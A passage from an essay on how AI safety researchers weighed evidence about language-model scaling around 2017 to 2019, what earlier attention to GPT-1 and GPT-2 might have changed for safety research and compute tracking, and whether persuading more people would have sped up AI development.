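Doubt about what a falling loss would bring was a good reason to leave safety plans unchanged. The signs that would have settled it accounted for less than 0.02 bits per character, and nobody in 2018 knew how to interpret them. The possible barriers to scaling that Anthropic described were also a good reason, since researchers could only find out whether they existed by building larger models. The cost argument was only partly justified. People took their growth rate from the best source available, but they didn't have to assume that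 slower growth would mean an AI winter.

Some people left their safety plans unchanged for bad reasons. They relied on old essays about neural networks instead of current papers, or they treated doubt about scale as a reason to ignore it.

One reader of Carlsmith's essay thought that the cost argument had been a good point at the time, but that those who predicted short timelines were right and deserved credit. The commenter who had described the argument agreed, and saw little sense in crediting people for being wrong for clear reasons. Crediting people only for being right is a fair way to decide whose forecasts to trust next, but it is less useful for judging a decision, because a sensible plan has to allow for the chance that its forecast is wrong.

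*The Scaling Hypothesis* proposes a better test, asking doubters what specific result would change their minds. If a doubter had written in 2018 that a single model doing many language tasks without task-specific training would be strong evidence, they would have had to reconsider when GPT-2 was announced in February 2019. Shah came close to doing this when he admitted that he had expected GPT-2's abilities to require a larger increase in scale.

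### What could earlier attention have changed?

Earlier attention to the evidence could have brought forward experiments on language models, but not by much. Before GPT-1 came out in June 2018, there was hardly a general language model worth trying to control. OpenAI released the smallest GPT-2 model in February 2019, and Ziegler and colleagues needed only a few thousand human comparisons for their experiments. Other groups could probably have tried similar experiments that spring, about a year before GPT-3.

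Training a researcher takes longer than training a model. A student who chose language models over reinforcement learning in 2017 would have been an experienced researcher by the time companies were selling chatbots. A moderate change of mind in 2017 or 2018 might have helped most by influencing what students chose to study, and it didn't require certainty about scale.

The benefit is less clear for earlier years. One participant in the 2020 discussion imagined a small organization, founded in 2010, that worked on the safety of scaled-up versions of that year's best AI. Much of its work would probably have been a dead end, because deep learning had yet to displace other methods. Its early results might have attracted money and talent that it could later have moved to neural networks. It might also have become a laughingstock by 2015 and discredited the subject.

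The same writer also worried that success could have led to a takeover of safety research, as had happened in nanotechnology. When government money arrived for that field, established scientists pushed out its founder, Eric Drexler, and spent the money on ordinary materials research that they called nanotechnology. Another participant suggested, more modestly, that an early organization could have built datasets and public rankings, which often stay useful after the methods first tested on them are obsolete.

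Belief in scale would also have changed what safety researchers thought they should watch. *On AI and Compute* predicted that hardware would become sufficient first and that the final breakthroughs would come in software, where they would be hard to monitor or foresee. If progress depended mainly on scale, the important projects would need thousands of chips and a great deal of money, which are much easier to notice than a new idea. Researchers could have begun in 2018 to study how to track large training runs, using OpenAI's method of estimating their size.

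However, persuading more people could also have sped up AI development. *Just Pivot to AI* treats every new believer before ChatGPT as a harm, because some of them would have gone on to build larger models. A writer in another discussion argued nearly the opposite, that if people underrate AI for years, they can scale it up explosively once they notice, with far more disruption. The writer guessed that avoiding this was worth more than all the extra safety research that slower progress over the previous five years would have allowed.

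By 2019 Google, Microsoft and OpenAI already had teams building larger language models. A hundred more safety researchers who believed in scale would probably have done little to speed up that work, but they would have made a large difference to safety research, where so few people worked on language models.
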